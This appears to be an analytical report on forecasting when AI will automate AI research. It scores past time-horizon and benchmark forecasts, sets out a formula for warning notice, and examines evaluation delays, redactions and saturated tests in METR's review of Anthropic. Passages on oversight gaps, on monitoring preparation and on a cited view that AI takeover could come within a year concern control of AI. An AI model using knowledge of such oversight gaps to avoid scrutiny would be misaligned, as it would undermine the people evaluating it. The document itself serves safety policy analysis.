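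A break in loss also doesn't reliably indicate a break in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress that does not show up in the loss.

The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but the ECI and METR's MCI index did not. On December 5, METR's researchers hypothesized that this was because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, for example by reasoning at greater length, so a better base model does not always score proportionally better on benchmarks, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For forecasting automated research, the lack of a break in the indices matters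 more than the sevenfold change in loss, because the indices measure finished models doing tasks.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project used its results in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. From METR's central estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, they concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic works if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

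The forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) used several methods. SAR here means the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research ideas, rising at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' own estimates of their uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
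| Automation levels | Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing factor by which each ECI point raises uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop, assuming that software alone can sustain it | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

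The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The uplift-per-index-point method gives December if employees' reports of uplift are accurate, and July if almost all of the speed-up has come in the past year. The labour-uplift and automation methods leave out any further acceleration caused by AI, which would make their dates too late. But if employees overstate their uplift, the mid-2028 date is too early.

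The last method gives the earliest date for SAR, February 2027. The forecasters conditioned the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and took the median SAR date among them. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

The date moves so far because histories that already have a 1.7-fold speed-up usually also have very capable AI researchers and a strong feedback loop. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later again, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the histories that passed the first filter.

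Such histories had a probability below 4% in the model, and filtering for them treats the 1.7 as a fact. METR's evidence is much less definite. If a forecaster gives a speed-up this large a 4% probability, and METR's findings are five times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, the probability should rise to about 17%. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 24, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might justify so high a ratio.

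The input also depends on which of METR's ratios the forecaster chooses. With 1.4, the ratio for all developers, and the same 80% share, the speed-up is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a result at the top of that range would give little reason to change the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues each now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, based on all the methods and other evidence rather than the February date alone. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Davidson, whose model they used, is less confident that progress will keep accelerating and thinks the evidence "could still go either way".

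Several methods give a date of 2027, but their inputs overlap. METR's estimate, the employees' reports of uplift and the records of automation all come from Anthropic, so anything unusual about that company affects most of the estimates in the table.

The filtered model's median history also assumes that AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI researchers' complaints about their agents' judgement, or with the models' weak results when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. If AI's taste is worse than the model assumes, AI may have sped up research mostly by writing code and running more experiments. That would be compatible with METR's finding, but more of the researcher's job would remain to be automated than the February date implies.

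## How have earlier extrapolations fared?

Anyone can check a forecast of a measured trend against the results of new models. Most such forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasts of when AI will automate research are much harder to check, because it hasn't happened yet.

### The seven-month doubling time

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts that faster pace at one doubling every three to five months, but METR had too few models to be sure. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon at the time. It uses a doubling time of four months for the faster trend.

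| Best model | If horizons doubled every 7 months | Every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (tested by November 2026) | 7.9 hours | 37 hours | about 40 hours |

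The last measurement comes from TH2 and the others from TH1.1. By November 2026, extrapolating the seven-month doubling trend gave a horizon five times too short. Horizons had doubled 5.3 times in 21 months, or once every 119 days, well below the original 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval allowed for scatter around a steady trend, but growth sped up.

The change of tasks doesn't explain the miss. On the original suite, METR measured a time horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, about twice what a seven-month doubling time starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give. Even if the human times for TH2 are double what they should be, the doubling time since February 2025 is still only 147 days.

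The four-month trend did very well, but nobody had a strong reason to prefer it in March 2025, when it was supported by little more than one year of models and the slower trend by six.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth, by then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. So far, that forecast has erred in the other direction. METR found a doubling time of 110 days on TH2, which is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

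### Greenblatt's and Cotra's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt began 2025 thinking AI progress might be exceptionally fast that year. One sign would have been a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the task suite METR was then using.

In his August 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But he thought a single jump when o3 came out might explain the difference, and he expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

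The time horizon continued to double every 135 days. It rose from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is 3.5 doublings in 470 days. If it had doubled every 170 days, it would have reached only 24 hours. Greenblatt's forecast also implied a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. At METR's latest pace, the horizon would reach that length in March 2027.

Another of his predictions is still open. He gave a 25% chance that models would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and calculated that this would require the horizon to double every 96 days. If the 80% horizon is now between a sixth and a quarter of 40 hours, or about 7 to 10 hours, doubling every 110 days would bring it to one month between February and April 2028, shortly after his deadline.

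In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt later expected that AI might speed up research engineering at frontier companies about twofold by early 2027. He also expected it to succeed on its own, more often than not, at tasks that take one of the company's engineers a full work day when that engineer has little background on the task.

A twofold speed-up seems about right or too low, since Thomas Kwa put total uplift at Anthropic at a factor of about 2.5. Whether the work-day prediction has held depends on whose records are used. Models have passed that level on METR's tasks, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

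His estimates of the effect on research as a whole look low if METR is right about Anthropic. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he privately put the uplift to all AI research labour at 1.7. In November METR calculated that AI was making *overall progress* at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which would take a labour uplift much larger than 1.7.

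In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon reported on METR's chart by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The record was then about five hours. Growth at the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year would have brought it to a little less than 20 hours, and she added some in case the recent speed-up was real.

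Seven weeks later, she called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out with a horizon of about 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

The 40-hour horizon that Faisal reported in November is at the top of her January range. At the 110-day pace, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by December 31, so her January median looks about one doubling too low and her March guess about one doubling too high. But the March guess could still prove right, because Epoch AI's rough conversion from the ECI gives Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a horizon of about 100 hours.

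Forecasts of a horizon's level are harder to score than forecasts of its growth. ErnestScribbler found that a bias in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the ratio of 52 hours to 24. Cotra's prediction was also above the range its test could measure reliably. METR considers TH1.1 measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could check a forecast of 24 hours until METR had built a new suite.

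Cotra's January forecast for the ECI was also too low. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, but it had already reached 174 in November. The five-point difference is roughly four months of progress at the pace she assumed.

### A survey on benchmarks and revenue

Forecasters have also tried to predict benchmark scores directly. After one such exercise, Eli Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects. Partly because of this surprise, he moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

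A later group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and they were unusually bullish about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
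|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

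The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench, and too low for OSWorld and Cybench. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

Some forecasters had help because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best known score on SWE-bench to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%, so those who answered late had less progress left to predict. Percentage scores also limit the size of a forecast's error. A forecast of 62% can be too low by at most 38 points, while revenue and time horizons have no upper limit.

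The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Cotra came third in this survey but made the same kinds of mistakes. She overestimated results on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and expected about $17 billion in revenue.

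The survey's most useful result for threshold dates is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected such machines later, with no statistically significant difference. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about automation, because one of them thinks the benchmarks have little to do with real work. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore don't show whose automation date is more likely to be right.

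### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The "AI 2027" group has published its dates often enough to show how threshold forecasts change. The table gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates. They have twice changed the milestone they emphasise, so only rows with the same milestone are comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
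| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Published with "AI 2027" |
| December 2025 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model that projected less early help from AI |
| December 2025 | **Automated Coder** (new milestone) | late 2029 | early 2032 | First forecast of this milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and strong new models |
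| August 2026 | Automated Coder | slightly earlier or unchanged | slightly earlier or unchanged | New methods based on uplift and revenue gave similar dates |
| August 2026 | **Superhuman AI Researcher** (new milestone) | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's | Forecast from the same model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

Lifland and Kokotajlo stated their December 2025 medians alongside the new AI Futures Model, in some cases in January. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains the steps in between. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after correcting errors in the old model and seeing METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, when the new model produced its first results. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029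 in August, after a conversation with Greenblatt.

Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, exaggerated this delay by comparing the original forecast's most likely year with the new median. When "AI 2027" came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The most likely year comes before the median if the distribution has a long tail of later years.

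In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for both the Automated Coder and AGI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland settled on 4.5. The reasons included METR's new task suite and the horizons of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. About a third of Kokotajlo's shift came from lowering the horizon he thought automation required, which is a judgement and not part of the measured trend.

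The shift in November was larger for the other authors, who had expected a Superhuman AI Researcher later than Kokotajlo did. Lifland and colleagues call METR's study the biggest reason for the shift.

Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same study more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that some are now overreacting.

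### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario contained enough specific numbers for its authors to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario, so a grade of 50% means that events took twice as long. The overall grade for 2025 was about 65%, with large differences between measures:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
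- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Compared with the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error, it grew at 66%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company.
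- Uplift was well behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began.

The overall grade depends on how the individual grades are combined. The 15 predictions have a mean grade of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power. The group averaged the category grades instead, so that computing power would not dominate the result.

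By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may come from a change in what they graded, because they had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that actual results fell well short of. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo noted that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%.

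Three months later, the group concluded that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the August grade, which covers many measures, some of them financial, while the November comparison uses only METR's estimate for Anthropic. But in February, this effect had been among the scenario's worst predictions, so the group's view of the measure closest to automated research had reversed within a year.

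The model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. One such surprise does not prove the model wrong, but it is a poor result for a forecast less than three months old. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

METR's estimate may also be too high. The 4% is a forecast scored against another estimate, and either could be at fault.

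### Is the pattern consistent enough to correct for?

The forecasts of time horizons all had doubling times that were too long. The seven-month doubling time was 1.8 times as long as the one that followed, and Greenblatt's 170 days was 1.3 times as long as the actual one. Cotra's January median implied a doubling time of about 185 days starting from Opus 4.5, around 1.5 times as long as the trend to the end of 2026 suggests. A forecaster might be tempted to shorten every doubling time by a third.

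But these three errors are nearly the same error, because all three forecasts gave weight to the slow growth before 2024 and were tested against the same faster period. Forecasts that put more weight on rapid change have overestimated progress. Examples include the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had considered plausible for August 2025 and most of the 2025 predictions in "AI 2027". In August 2025, Greenblatt responded to the latest error by expecting slower progress, and his next forecast was too slow.

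Revenue forecasts erred more consistently in one direction. Those from the survey respondents and Cotra were much too low, and even the one in "AI 2027" was slightly low, though all of these forecasts concern the same year.

Correcting the doubling time would not much change the forecast for a nearby threshold. At 110 days per doubling, the 50% horizon reaches a working month in early July 2027. Dividing the doubling time by 1.5 brings that forward to April, and multiplying it by 1.5 delays it to late October. An error as large as those of the past two years therefore moves this date by three or four months, whereas forecasts of automation can differ by years depending on whether a one-month horizon is considered enough.

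The threshold forecasts have a different problem: forecasters revise them in the same direction several times in a row. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. He then moved it later twice, to 2035, and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median was 2070 in 2018. By the end of 2022 it had fallen to 2027, and it then rose to the end of 2030 before falling again.

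A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If someone at 2050 expects to be at 2040 next year, they already have reason to move. Long runs in one direction therefore suggest that the forecaster reacted too little each time, which is also Mowshowitz's complaint about November. (The rule applies strictly to the probability of an event by a fixed date. A median can drift later simply because time passes and nothing happens.)

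A run of revisions in one direction doesn't show when the direction will change, though. In April 2025, someone extrapolating from Lifland's five moves toward earlier dates would have moved their own forecast earlier, just before he moved his four years in the other direction. The same person might have extrapolated the new trend toward later dates in January 2026, just before it reversed again.

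### Why nobody can fully score a threshold date yet

A median forecast of 2030 gives the event even odds of happening before or after that year, so evidence against the forecast builds only slowly while the event hasn't happened. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2026, and another gave 5%. If it doesn't happen, the first had assigned 80% to that outcome and the second 95%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the second by only 54% to 46%.

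A crossing would be much more informative. If the same two forecasters had given probabilities of 25% and 5% to a crossing in 2027 and it happened that year, the evidence would favour the first by five to one. Until the threshold is crossed, forecasts can be shown to be too early but not too late. For example, Greenblatt expects Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to have proved wrong by the middle of that year.

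Scoring the trend behind a predicted date does not solve this, because a forecaster may predict the time horizon perfectly and still be wrong about how long a horizon AI needs to automate research.

Judgments about which forecast was more accurate can also reverse before the outcome is known. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something. In August 2026, he judged that 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he thought that AI would probably take over all of AI research in 2027. If it does, the model's date will have been too late, but closer than his own.

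*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It leaves the other four open or finds them too early to grade. To limit hindsight, it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

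Even when AI research has been automated, it may be hard to tell. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the leading AI company would be close to full automation by the end of 2026, meaning that firing all its technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. No company will run that experiment, or make the choice that defines the Automated Coder. Greenblatt expects judgements about automation to be slow and messy, and slower still if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Cotra and Anthropic already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for acceleration, which is lower than full automation.

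## How much warning does an extrapolation give?

A forecast leaves room for preparation only if people learn early enough that the threshold is near. Suppose a company agrees to start preparing when a model reaches a warning level W, somewhere below the threshold H. If time horizons double every D days, the best horizon takes D × log₂(H / W) days to grow from W to H. The company can't use all of that time, because somebody first has to test the model, interpret the results and report them. Let L be this delay, counted from the day the model exists to the day of a judgement that others can act on. The time left over is the notice:

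notice = D × log₂(H / W) − L

If the warning level is one eighth of the threshold, three doublings separate the two. At 131 days each, they take 393 days, and subtracting the 113-day delay leaves 280 days of notice, or about nine months. For a threshold of one working month (167 hours), the warning level is 21 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days starting from Claude Opus 4.6, it passes 21 hours in May 2026, others can act on the warning from September, and the horizon reaches one working month in June 2027.

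If the doubling time halves to 65.5 days, the three doublings take 197 days, and the same delay leaves about 83 days of notice. Notice falls by 70% although growth is only twice as fast, because testing and reporting take as long as before. With a doubling time of 38 days, there would be no notice. To restore the 280 days of notice at the 65.5-day pace, the company would need a warning level of one sixty-fourth of the threshold, or 2.6 hours, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025.

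Growth could also speed up after the warning. If the growth rate doubled on the day the warning became usable, the remaining 280 days would shrink to 140. This is a realistic danger, since AI that can nearly automate research is probably already speeding that research up.

### Where the 113 days went

The delay in this example comes from METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

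| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Anthropic's report describes its models as of this date | 0 |
| August 12 | METR's access to company records begins | 28 |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| October 29 | METR's access ends | 106 |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review | 113 |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met its threshold | 118 |

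The 78 days of access account for most of the delay, but a much lighter review took almost as long. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR published it on October 20, day 97. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

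People inside the company can act sooner than outsiders. Chan and Huamani note that on September 12, while METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. That was day 59, almost eight weeks before outsiders had METR's judgement.

The 113 days are also a minimum, since the models may have existed before July 15. For a model finished just after that date, the delay could be about 295 days, with six months until the next reporting date and another 113 days for the review. In the 131-day example, that leaves 98 days of notice. If horizons doubled every 65.5 days, the review would come out about 98 days after the crossing. Other documents might give an earlier warning, such as the system card a company publishes with test results when it releases a model.

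### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Even on day 113, METR gave no definite answer. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The relevant condition was that AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

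Anthropic and METR differed only slightly. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". METR had calculated 1.97, only 1.5% short of a doubling, but its interval for the change of pace in benchmark scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could show whether the company was above or below two.

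On November 6, the day after METR's study came out, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her conclusion holds only if Anthropic had never sustained a much faster pace than the average METR used for comparison.

Zinner traces how Anthropic's position changed over two weeks in successive versions of its share prospectus. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

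A day before that declaration, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold. Cotra bases this on progress already measured and Anthropic on progress it expects, and the policy allows either basis.

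A declaration based on expectations can give much more notice, because the company doesn't have to wait for new models to confirm the trend. If its forecast is good, the warning could come before a model reaches the warning level, which would make L negative. But outsiders can't judge Anthropic's forecast, because the prospectus doesn't specify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On day 118, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding and had not yet fully responded to it.

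### Internal models, saturated tests and redacted evidence

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than its top Mythos model. Forecasters who date models by their release have no date for Model 2, so its abilities will affect their charts only once a public model matches them or if Anthropic publishes its scores.

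Forecasters can lose months of warning even when testing is quick. METR added Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to its chart between two and four weeks after their release. If a company's best internal model were four months ahead of its best public one (an invented figure), a forecaster watching that chart would be about four and a half to five months behind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reduces this problem by covering Model 2 as well as Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all of the report's 186 pages new, which suggests that outsiders had known little before the middle of August.

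Saturated tests cause a different delay, because evaluators have to look for other evidence or build harder tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of research ability no longer showed the limits of its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a sample this small. METR asked for larger surveys and more leading indicators.

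METR thought the evidence in that report was too weak to support its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields. Waiting about three months had settled the question, but it would have been a poor way to learn that a model was dangerous, because the model had already been released.

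In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on the earlier trend and on limited extra evidence from Anthropic. Using a trend to fill gaps in a measurement is reasonable but makes a break in the trend harder to notice. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently because its best task-based tests were saturated.

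METR's time-horizon chart had the same problem. The 21-hour warning level is above the 16 hours that TH1.1 can measure reliably. METR announced that limit on May 8 and published the first TH2 results on November 20, 196 days later. The best horizon probably passed 21 hours in early August, if we work back from 40 hours at 110 days per doubling. Readers of the chart therefore learned of it about three and a half months late, close to the 113-day delay in the Anthropic case.

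A lower warning level would have avoided this, because a level is only useful if the test can still measure it when models reach it. TH1.1 could still measure one sixteenth of a working month, or about ten hours. METR posted a horizon above that for Opus 4.6 on February 20, about 16 months before the 131-day line reaches a working month.

Redactions delay action by anyone who needs to check the evaluator's verdict, even if they don't delay the verdict itself. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

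A regulator who has to justify an order, or a competitor whom Anthropic asks to slow down, may need more than METR's word. Seeing the redacted evidence might not convince them either, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. Until someone outside gets to see it, regulators and competitors still face the delay that has ended for METR.

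Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could start on a new model immediately instead of waiting for a report and then requesting data. If this cut the delay from 113 days to 40 (another invented figure), notice in the main example would rise from 280 days to 353. At the faster pace, it would nearly double, from about 83 days to 156. Embedded evaluators would not help people outside the company check the verdict if the company could still redact the evidence.

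### When should a company act?

If a company takes a year to build the security and monitoring it needs, a false alarm means that they are ready long before they are needed, while a missed alarm means that a model crosses the threshold before they are ready.

One rule is to have everything ready by the forecast's median date. If the forecast is well calibrated, AI will cross the threshold before that date half the time. The rule also fails when the forecast changes suddenly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028, so a company that followed the rule and needed a year to build would have planned to start at the end of 2027. By November, he thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

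A more cautious company could prepare by the date that has a 10% chance of coming after the crossing. It would be late only one time in ten, but the other nine times it would adopt protections before they were necessary. Strict security slows researchers down, and a company that moves early may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to act on the next one.

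The better of the two dates depends on how the costs compare. Say that each month of being ready too early costs c and each month of being late costs m. Let p be the probability that the crossing comes before the planned date. Moving that date slightly later saves c if the crossing is still ahead, which has probability 1 − p, and costs m if it has already happened. The expected cost is lowest where the two balance:

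(1 − p) × c = p × m, so p = c / (c + m)

The median is therefore the right date for the company to be ready by only if being a month late is as bad as being a month early. If being late is nine times as bad, the right date is the 10% date, and if it is 99 times as bad, the 1% date. For security against the theft of a model that can automate research, being late is surely much worse than being early, which makes the median hard to defend. Halting development is different because a false alarm would do so much harm. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

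The 10% date depends on the early tail of the forecast, the part forecasters know least about. The speed-up in November, which was unexpected under the AI Futures Project's model, lay in that tail.

Under the third rule, the company starts preparing when a test shows that a model has reached the warning level, whatever the date. Anyone with the test results can check whether the condition holds, without trusting a forecaster's model. The companies' frameworks already use capability thresholds in a similar way. The rule gives a false alarm if the test overstates what models can do in practice, or if progress stalls just after the warning. The warning comes too late or not at all if the test is saturated, if nobody tests the internal models, or if growth speeds up so much that the company has less than the year it needs to prepare.

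Choosing the warning level still requires a forecast of the pace. If preparation takes P days, the notice has to be at least P, so the warning level can be no higher than

W = H / 2^((P + L) / D)

With a year of preparation, a delay of 113 days and a threshold of 167 hours, the highest safe warning level is about 13 hours if horizons double every 131 days. If they double every 65.5 days, it is about one hour, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. A company that sets its trigger at 13 hours is therefore assuming the slower pace, even if its rule doesn't mention a date.

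The company also has to decide how to treat measurement error. With a trigger at 13 hours, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would not have set it off, but the top of the interval (66 hours) would have. Acting on the top of the interval is more cautious because the company is less likely to miss a real crossing, though it would also get more false alarms. Acting on the 10% date instead of the median involves a similar tradeoff.

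### Are forecasts too unstable to bind anyone?

Forecasts can change faster than companies can carry out their plans. Within two weeks of METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz had collected revised views from several prominent people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. A legal duty tied to an August forecast would have looked out of date by the end of November. A company allowed to pick its own forecaster could pick one whose date suited it.

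One reply is that a rule can bind a company to a procedure instead of a date. The rule would name the data, the method and the forecast percentile in advance, and require a new calculation every quarter, so the date would change with the evidence. The rule could also make the company move preparation forward as soon as the forecast gets earlier, but let it postpone preparation only after the forecast has stayed later for, say, six months. This would stop the company from relaxing after every reassuring result.

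Instability is also a reason to act sooner when acting too late is worse than acting too early. Suppose the median date is 24 months away and the possible dates follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of six months, the 10% date is about 16 months away. With a standard deviation of 12 months, it is less than nine months away. Under the cost formula, a company should therefore act earlier when forecasters disagree, rather than wait for them to agree.

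The existing thresholds also aren't especially stable. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, and the last changed the threshold for automated research a week before the date that the August report describes. The company's November declaration also rests on a forecast, though one that outsiders can't inspect, so forecasts already influence when its safety plans take effect.

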